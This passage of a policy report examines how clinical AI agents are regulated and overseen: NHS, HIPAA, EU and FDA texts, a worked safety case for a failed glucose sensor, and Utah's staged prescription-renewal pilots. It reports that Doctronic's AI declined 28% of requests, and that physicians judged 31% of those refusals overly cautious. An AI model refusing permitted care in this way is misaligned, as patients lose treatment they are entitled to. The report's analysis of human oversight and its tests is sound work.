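England's National Health Service (NHS) has two older standards with legal force, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Each side must keep a hazard log, write a safety case, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. This division suits clinical agents because the manufacturer can show that a pump switches to its preset rate, but only the hospital knows whether a nurse is free to come. Neither standard prescribes a particular limit or fallback.

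In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, applies to both agents whether or not they are medical devices. It requires hospitals to restrict electronic health information to "persons or software programs" with access rights, give each user a unique identity, and record activity. An agent that works through a physician's login undermines all three requirements.

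The rule also requires a plan for operating in an emergency, but the plan's purpose is to protect the security of health information while critical processes continue. A hospital could satisfy it with secure backup records and still have no one to check the glucose of 40 patients. In January 2025 the government proposed further requirements, including the division of networks into separate segments, which would limit how far an intruder could spread. The proposal also calls for written procedures for restoring some systems within 72 hours, which is far too long to wait for a glucose controller.

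| Text | Limits | Fallback | Isolation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | | |
| EU AI Act (for devices, from August 2028) | No figures | People must be able to halt the system in a safe state; fail-safe plans are optional | Resilience to faults involving other systems; cybersecurity | Tests against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (NHS in England) | Chosen through the hazard log | Chosen through the hazard log | Chosen through the hazard log | Evidence for a safety case |
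| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Access to data only | Emergency plan for information systems | Separate access rights and user identities | Periodic evaluation of security |
| **Recognized standards** | | | | |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Manufacturer sets them | Defined fallback mode | Network failures within one closed-loop system | Controller tested against disturbances |
| IEC 62304 | None specified | None specified | Separation of software parts in class C | Tests of parts and of the whole, repeated after changes |
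| **Voluntary guidance and proposals** | | | | |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices (2023) | Manufacturer justifies them | Fallback modes and clear information for users | Communication failures | Simulation, hardware, and studies of users |
| FDA discussion paper (2026) | A person's check before irreversible actions | Deferral and escalation to clinicians | Resistance to hidden instructions | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation |

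### New work on standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that agents can use to communicate, and research on agent security and identity. If agents had a standard form of identity, a hospital could tell which supplier's agent sent an order and block only that agent. But the initiative covers agents in general and does not define a safe state for a patient. NIST has no power over hospitals, so its standards would bind them only if a regulator or a contract required it.

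The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US organization of physicians, published a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that, under its main principle, an agent may carry out clinical functions only if evidence supports it and it maintains its performance. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that the questions are also meant to guide decisions on liability and licensure. At the end of the month, the AMA gave its views on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

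Questions like these are a good start for a hospital committee, but the renewal agent requires much more specific decisions. If the committee agreed that the agent may renew spironolactone for patients with a recent potassium result, it would still have to decide whether "recent" means three months or twelve, how many renewals the agent may issue before a pharmacist reviews them, and whether 300 correct orders are enough evidence or 3,000. Even after naming an accountable physician, it would have to decide who responds when the gateway refuses an order on a Friday evening. The AMA cannot enforce the answers either, though courts and insurers may come to use them to judge whether care was reasonable.

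### What none of the texts requires

**Action rates.** None of the laws and standards in the table sets a maximum number of actions per hour or day, either for one patient or across all patients. The closest is the FDA's idea that a person would check each irreversible action separately before the agent takes it. An agent could still make 2,000 reversible dose changes in an hour without triggering that check, and staff could not reverse that many in time.

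**Fallback capacity.** IEC 60601-1-10 requires a fallback mode, but no text in the table requires a hospital to show that it has the staff to run one. Article 26 of the AI Act comes close, requiring hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support. DCB0160 requires management to provide enough resources for managing clinical risk. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, requires hospitals to have adequate numbers of nurses. These three duties are general, so a hospital with two clinicians on standby could probably claim to comply with all of them, even though the renewal agent's safe mode in the earlier example needed five.

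**Faults that pass between suppliers.** One company's AI scribe might record a false aspirin allergy, causing another company's prescription-renewal agent to decline the patient's aspirin. Article 15 of the AI Act applies in principle, since it covers faults that arise from interaction with other systems. But it places the duty on each provider separately, and the two providers may not know that their products are used in the same hospital. IEC 60601-1-10 covers components of one closed-loop system, and the scribe and renewal agent do not form such a system.

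DCB0160 fits best because it requires the NHS hospital to assess the agent in the setting where it will work. IEC 80001-1, a voluntary standard on connecting medical devices and health software, takes a similar approach. Neither standard specifically requires anyone to trace a false entry through both products or to warn other hospitals that use the same pair. A hospital can add those duties to its contracts, for example by requiring each supplier to report a fault within a day and to keep the source labels on copied entries.

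### A safety case for a lost glucose sensor

A safety case can cover what the standards leave open, because it starts from a claim about the patient. For the infusion agent, one claim might be:

*When the glucose sensor fails, a nurse measures the patient's glucose within 30 minutes and it has not fallen below 4.0 mmol/L, in at least 99 of 100 failures.*

The argument divides this into three steps, all of which have to succeed. The pump must change to a safe setting in time, that setting must keep glucose at or above 4.0 until the nurse comes, and the nurse must come within 30 minutes. If the steps fail at rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, then

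chance that the claim fails ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃

This holds even if the failures have a common cause, so the hospital does not have to assume that they are independent.

Before collecting evidence, someone should try to prove the claim wrong. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt the argument a *defeater*. Suppose the last valid reading was 5.3 mmol/L and glucose was falling by 0.05 a minute. That is just above the 5.25 at which the gateway would have stopped the insulin. Stopping at the first missed reading would involve the 25-minute delay used earlier to calculate that threshold. The gateway, however, waits for three missed readings, which adds ten minutes:

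5.3 − 0.05 × 35 = 3.55 mmol/L

The true figure could be even lower, because the pump then keeps delivering insulin at the preset rate. The claim is therefore false for this patient, even if every component works as designed.

To fix this, a second rule has the gateway stop the insulin and call a nurse at the first missed reading if glucose was falling at that rate and the last reading was below 5.75 mmol/L. The same patient's glucose then falls no lower than 5.3 − 0.05 × 25 = 4.05 mmol/L. A sensor that reads 0.1 mmol/L too high would use up this small margin, so the hospital would need to raise both thresholds to allow for sensor error.

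After this correction, the evidence might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Highest failure rate the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump changes to the right setting in time | 3,000 varied trials, no failures | Lost messages may come in clusters on a real ward | 0.1% |
| Glucose stays at or above 4.0 until the nurse comes | 3,000 different virtual patients, none below 4.0 | Real ward patients may vary more | 0.1% for the virtual patients, unknown for real ones |
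| Nurse measures glucose within 30 minutes | 20 drills, all successful | Staff may respond faster when someone is observing | 14% |

Even if the virtual patients are perfectly realistic, the total is 14.2%, and the claim allows only 1%. More tests of the pump would hardly help, since reducing its figure to zero would still leave 14.1%. The first two steps account for 0.2%, which leaves 0.8% for the nurses. By the rule of three, showing that the nurses are within that limit takes 375 timely responses without a failure. At seven fallbacks a day, this would take the ward nearly eight weeks.

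The hospital could protect the infusion patients by assigning them an extra nurse for those eight weeks, but the 375 responses would then support the claim only for a ward with an extra nurse. When the nurse leaves, the hospital would have to collect the evidence again or accept a weaker claim.

The doubt about virtual patients is harder to quantify. Pathmanathan and colleagues define a model's credibility as trust in its predictions for a particular use. The artificial pancreas simulation they review tested whether the controller was stable. Success in that test does not establish that the same equations can predict what happens to a ward patient after a sensor fails. The hospital could compare the simulation with glucose measurements from its own patients whose insulin was interrupted for other reasons. If real glucose fell faster than in the simulation, the second step would fail, regardless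 of the results for the 3,000 virtual patients.

A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". To avoid this, the hospital can ask someone outside the project to look for defeaters, and record any that remain unresolved. The hospital should also list the changes that reopen each step, such as a new version of the model, different pump software or fewer nurses at night.

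### Mandatory rules or flexible guidance

One argument for mandatory rules is that hospitals pay for safeguards, while patients would suffer most of the harm from a failure. Clinicians on standby cost money every day, but the failure they guard against may not happen for years, and a hospital that pays for them is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Companies have also been slow to add protection on their own. The maker of the Therac-25 agreed to add an independent circuit to stop the radiation beam only after the FDA had declared the machine defective. Waiting for accidents to reveal which rules are necessary is risky because, as Vaidya notes, an agent can cause significant harm before a clinician can intervene.

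Flexible guidance makes more sense for numerical limits. A national cap of 100 dose changes a day would restrict a health system that receives 2,000 requests a day but have no effect on a clinic that receives 50. A limit can also cause unexpected harm, as the nearly hard stop in the Philadelphia trial did. If the law had required that stop, the hospitals could not have switched it off so easily.

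The evidence on clinical agents is too thin to justify fixed national limits, but it does justify requiring each hospital to write down its own limits, test its fallback with the staff who will be on duty, and report each time the fallback fails. Regulators could later use those reports to set national limits. The AMA has called for oversight in proportion to risk, so hospitals would not have to do the same work for an agent that schedules appointments.

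The FDA is also considering accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and so has a commercial interest, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. Until someone finds the fault, only a cap on the agent's actions limits how many patients it reaches. A regulator that accepts less evidence therefore has more reason to make such a cap a condition of release.

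## Releasing an agent in stages: Utah's prescription renewal pilots

Staged release is one way to apply such a cap. People review everything the agent does at first, then review less as evidence accumulates. Utah has been trying this publicly since January 2026 with Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions that patients request from home.

State rules would normally forbid an AI from renewing prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set particular rules aside for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces them agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. All parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The state's licensing division promised not to act against the AI's renewals for 12 months. Patients kept their legal remedies, and the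 office can end the agreement at any time.

### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, provided a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its task is narrower than that of the invented renewal agent, which adjusts doses. But the list still includes drugs that can cause harm, such as spironolactone, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and glipizide, a diabetes drug that can lower blood glucose to dangerous levels.

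Each request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
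4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug calls for.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The AI must also refer a case when information conflicts, when the drug may be causing a complication, or when the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

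Doctronic's main evidence before release did not come from renewing prescriptions. In its proposal, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which both of its founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether the AI notices that an old prescription has become unsafe.

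### 250 patients in all, or 250 for each group of drugs

The signed agreement has three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. In the third stage, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The limit was originally 250 in total, but the state later changed it to 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A group moves to the next stage only with the office's approval. Published accounts differ on the limit. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) described 250 patients overall, as the agreement does, while Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note published a week earlier, reported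 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

This change matters a great deal for the riskier drugs. Five of the 192 drugs on the list are blood thinners or similar drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven in 250 would be for these five drugs. Even if physicians agreed with the AI on all seven, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 35%. Agreement on all of 250 requests for these drugs would lower that upper limit to 1.2%.

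The groups may still be too broad. If they match the nine classes in the drug list, the cardiovascular group includes spironolactone and more than 40 other drugs, most of which need less monitoring. The AI could advance to the next stage based on its record with cholesterol tablets, and then renew spironolactone without a physician's approval.

It is also unclear whether all 1,000 renewals will be reviewed. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases at that stage, but the agreement requires a review of every case. If 2% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a full review could find all 20, but a 10% sample would contain only about two.

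### What Legion's pass marks can detect

Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, sets minimum rates for two stages. According to a comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewals are issued. They must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

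Legion's scope is also narrower. Its AI renews maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must refer the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

More than 98% of 250 allows four disagreements, because five would be exactly 98%. The 95% confidence interval for four in 250 extends to a true rate of about 4%. The later stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the interval for that result extends to about 1.7%. The table shows how often an AI would pass by luck or fail by bad luck:

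| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 4% | 3% | Practically zero |

An AI whose decisions physicians would dispute 2% of the time in the long run does not meet the 98% standard, but it would have a nearly even chance of passing the first 250 requests. Reviewing the next 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, but physicians no longer check those renewals before they go to pharmacies, so about 20 disputed renewals would already have been sent.

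Reviewing all 1,250 requests before issue would avoid this. At four minutes each, the reviews would take physicians about 83 hours, the same as under the present plan, which also has them review every request. But 1,000 more patients would have to wait for a physician before getting their tablets.

### Results to September 2026

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

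The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI. If a second physician had also checked the approved renewals and had doubts about 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only 83% of cases. Even 97% agreement would fail Legion's standard, since it amounts to seven or eight disagreements in 250 cases.

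The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but a retuned AI would decide some cases differently, so physician agreement measured before the change would no longer fully apply.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents and that the known disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

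On October 22, the public radio station KUER published newer figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, as noted earlier. That is about 26%, far below the 72% published in May. The 72% may leave out people who gave up or failed the identity check, but neither account explains the difference.

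Low volume also slows progress from one stage to the next. If each completed renewal counts toward the 250 for its group, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI about safety concerns. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is above 2%. At that rate, the hypothetical renewal agent, which handles 2,000 requests a day, would produce more than 40 such renewals daily. Doctronic says it has seen no adverse events. By the rule of three, zero adverse events in 600 renewals is still consistent with a true adverse event rate as high as one in 200.

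Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. The 12-month agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

### Agreement with physicians is not the same as safety

Legion's pass marks and most of Doctronic's results are based on how often physicians agree with the AI. Agreement is quick to measure, while an injury may take months to appear. But a physician who relies on the same information as the AI can make the same mistake, and Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If a patient on spironolactone has high potassium and the AI never asked for the test result, both may approve the renewal, and it would be recorded as a success.

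Physicians also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the state medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves. This is partly reassuring, since the AI's judgments seem no more unusual than a colleague's, but it makes a very high pass mark hard to interpret. If two careful physicians agree on about 91% of renewals and an AI scores 98% on similar cases, its reviewers may be approving whatever they see.

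A plain percentage also weights every disagreement equally, so four disputes over the length of a cholesterol prescription and four missed bleeding risks both produce 98.4% agreement.

Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". Someone who bleeds while taking apixaban will probably go to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. A company that never followed up with its patients could truthfully report no adverse events for a long time.

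For a better measure, two physicians would review each sampled request using the patient's full record, without seeing the AI's decision, and grade how much harm a wrong renewal could do. Staff would also phone a random sample of patients a few weeks later. The calls would catch problems that no reviewer could have predicted from the record. At ten minutes each, 200 calls a month would take about 33 hours.

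### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after the launch. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department mainly argued that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. In a separate statement, the department said the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law had not required it to consult the board.

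The department's argument was sound for April, but it would not justify the later stages, when physicians review renewals afterwards or not at all. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the state in May to object to this change, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

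Outside experts disagreed about the design. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards, while *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's regulatory approach flawed. Federal approval is also unresolved. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which has not yet settled its rules for such agents.

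Relations have improved since. The board now has a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals.

### Missing laboratory results and the case for access

In August, Jaiswal and colleagues raised a more specific objection in JAMA Internal Medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and they argued that rules cannot trigger escalation based on data the system does not have.

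The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered this problem in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacy record lacks kidney tests, blood pressures, new diagnoses and most allergies. The record may also list a drug as active after a doctor has stopped it. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record but decided only to encourage it. Doctronic must ask patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but patients may decline both if they give a reason.

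The office's main reason was access to care. It cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Many of these people have no record to retrieve, so strictly requiring one would exclude some of the people the pilot could help most. The office also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions based on little information. A busy clinician may approve a queue of requests with only a brief look at each.

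These are good arguments for renewing an antihistamine without a health record, but weaker ones for renewing drugs that require blood tests. The memorandum acknowledges that past results matter most in long-term illness. It also says that a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. A patient who runs out of spironolactone can use that month to get a potassium test.

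The office says it can accept the missing records partly because the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have laboratory results on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and soon after the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It includes no specific rule for spironolactone. The AI is supposed to ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but many people will not remember the date, let alone the result.

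The drug-by-drug rules are still the most useful part of the document. For the three blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would first get a 30-day supply and have to see a physician at about day 90. The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

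Jaiswal and colleagues also asked who is responsible for a wrong renewal. They reported that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. In May, the office had asked for changes to both terms. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance. Liability gives a company a reason to find its own errors, and a cap of a few hundred dollars would weaken that incentive.

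### The pilots added in October 2026

Utah expanded the program in October despite these disputes. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes new pilots in prescription renewal, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

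The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the one in which an AI issues first prescriptions. It may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It has to turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The state's rules for it differ from those for the renewal pilots:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose and treat milder acne |
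| Review before issue | One physician, 250 prescriptions per drug group | One physician, 250 requests | Two physicians working independently, hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's rules separate ordinary differences of opinion from dangerous failures, and allow no dangerous failures. The required agreement of 95% is therefore less lax than it looks next to Legion's 98%, even though Nolla's AI starts new treatments. In these rules, a hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always send the patient to a clinician.

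The rate of missed hard stops should be calculated only among patients who have a condition that requires one. If only 20 of 300 patients have such a condition and the AI catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The state could add invented patients to the test until the AI has faced 300 hard stops, which would lower that limit to 1% if it missed none. The state already has some of what it needs to do this, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to supply a demonstration version that the office can try to break and a list of the test cases they have used.

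Nolla's pilot also has a rule for returning to an earlier stage. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians return to reviewing every case. Outside auditors will check the decision logs.

The state may struggle to find enough volunteer reviewers. It mentioned about 40 new proposals in its slides for the medical board. If each needed a stage of 250 cases with two outside reviews per case, the total would be 20,000 reviews, or about 1,300 hours at four minutes each.

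### When to promote an agent, hold it or send it back

Utah's rule is that a missed benchmark stops the advance. A hospital releasing the renewal agent could use the same principle, with criteria closer to harm than a single rate of agreement. The figures below are illustrative and apply to each group of similar drugs separately:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Move forward | No unsafe renewal in 1,000 requests, judged by two physicians with the full record who have not seen the agent's decision |
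| Move forward | All 300 planted hard stops caught |
| Move forward | At least 90 days at the current stage, with telephone follow-up of a random sample of patients |
| Hold | The agent cannot see a test result that the drug requires |
| Hold | Only the developer has reviewed the results |
| Hold | The developer has changed the model or its thresholds since the test |
| Send back | A serious injury that the agent may have caused, or one missed hard stop |
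| Send back | Three or more unsafe renewals in a monthly random sample of 200 |

The agent must meet every condition for moving forward before it advances, but any one of the other conditions is enough to hold it or send it back. No unsafe renewals in 1,000 requests suggests a true rate below 0.3%. At that rate, a monthly sample of 200 would contain three or more unsafe renewals by chance only about once every three or four years. If the rate rose to 3%, a monthly sample would contain at least three 94% of the time.

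The 90-day minimum matters because the renewal agent handles 250 requests in three hours, long before any patient has taken enough tablets to be harmed. At Doctronic's volume, by contrast, some drug groups might take years to reach 1,000 requests. Physicians can keep approving those renewals because there are so few of them.

A hospital should also limit how many renewals the agent issues without prior review to the number its staff could review if the agent were moved back a stage. At the two minutes per draft assumed earlier, two standby clinicians can review 480 of the 2,000 daily renewals before issue. If the hospital has nobody else, it should let the agent issue no more than 480 a day without prior review. Otherwise, moving the agent back a stage would leave patients waiting for tablets, and managers would have a strong reason to overlook evidence against the agent.

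Sending an agent back to an earlier stage can be automatic, because a mistaken demotion mostly makes extra work for staff. Like a fallback, the demotion should usually cover only the affected drugs, unless the cause could affect others too. Someone who does not work for the developer should decide whether the agent moves forward again. The agent should also repeat the whole stage, because its earlier clean record came from a version that turned out to be unsafe or from a test that did not detect the problem.
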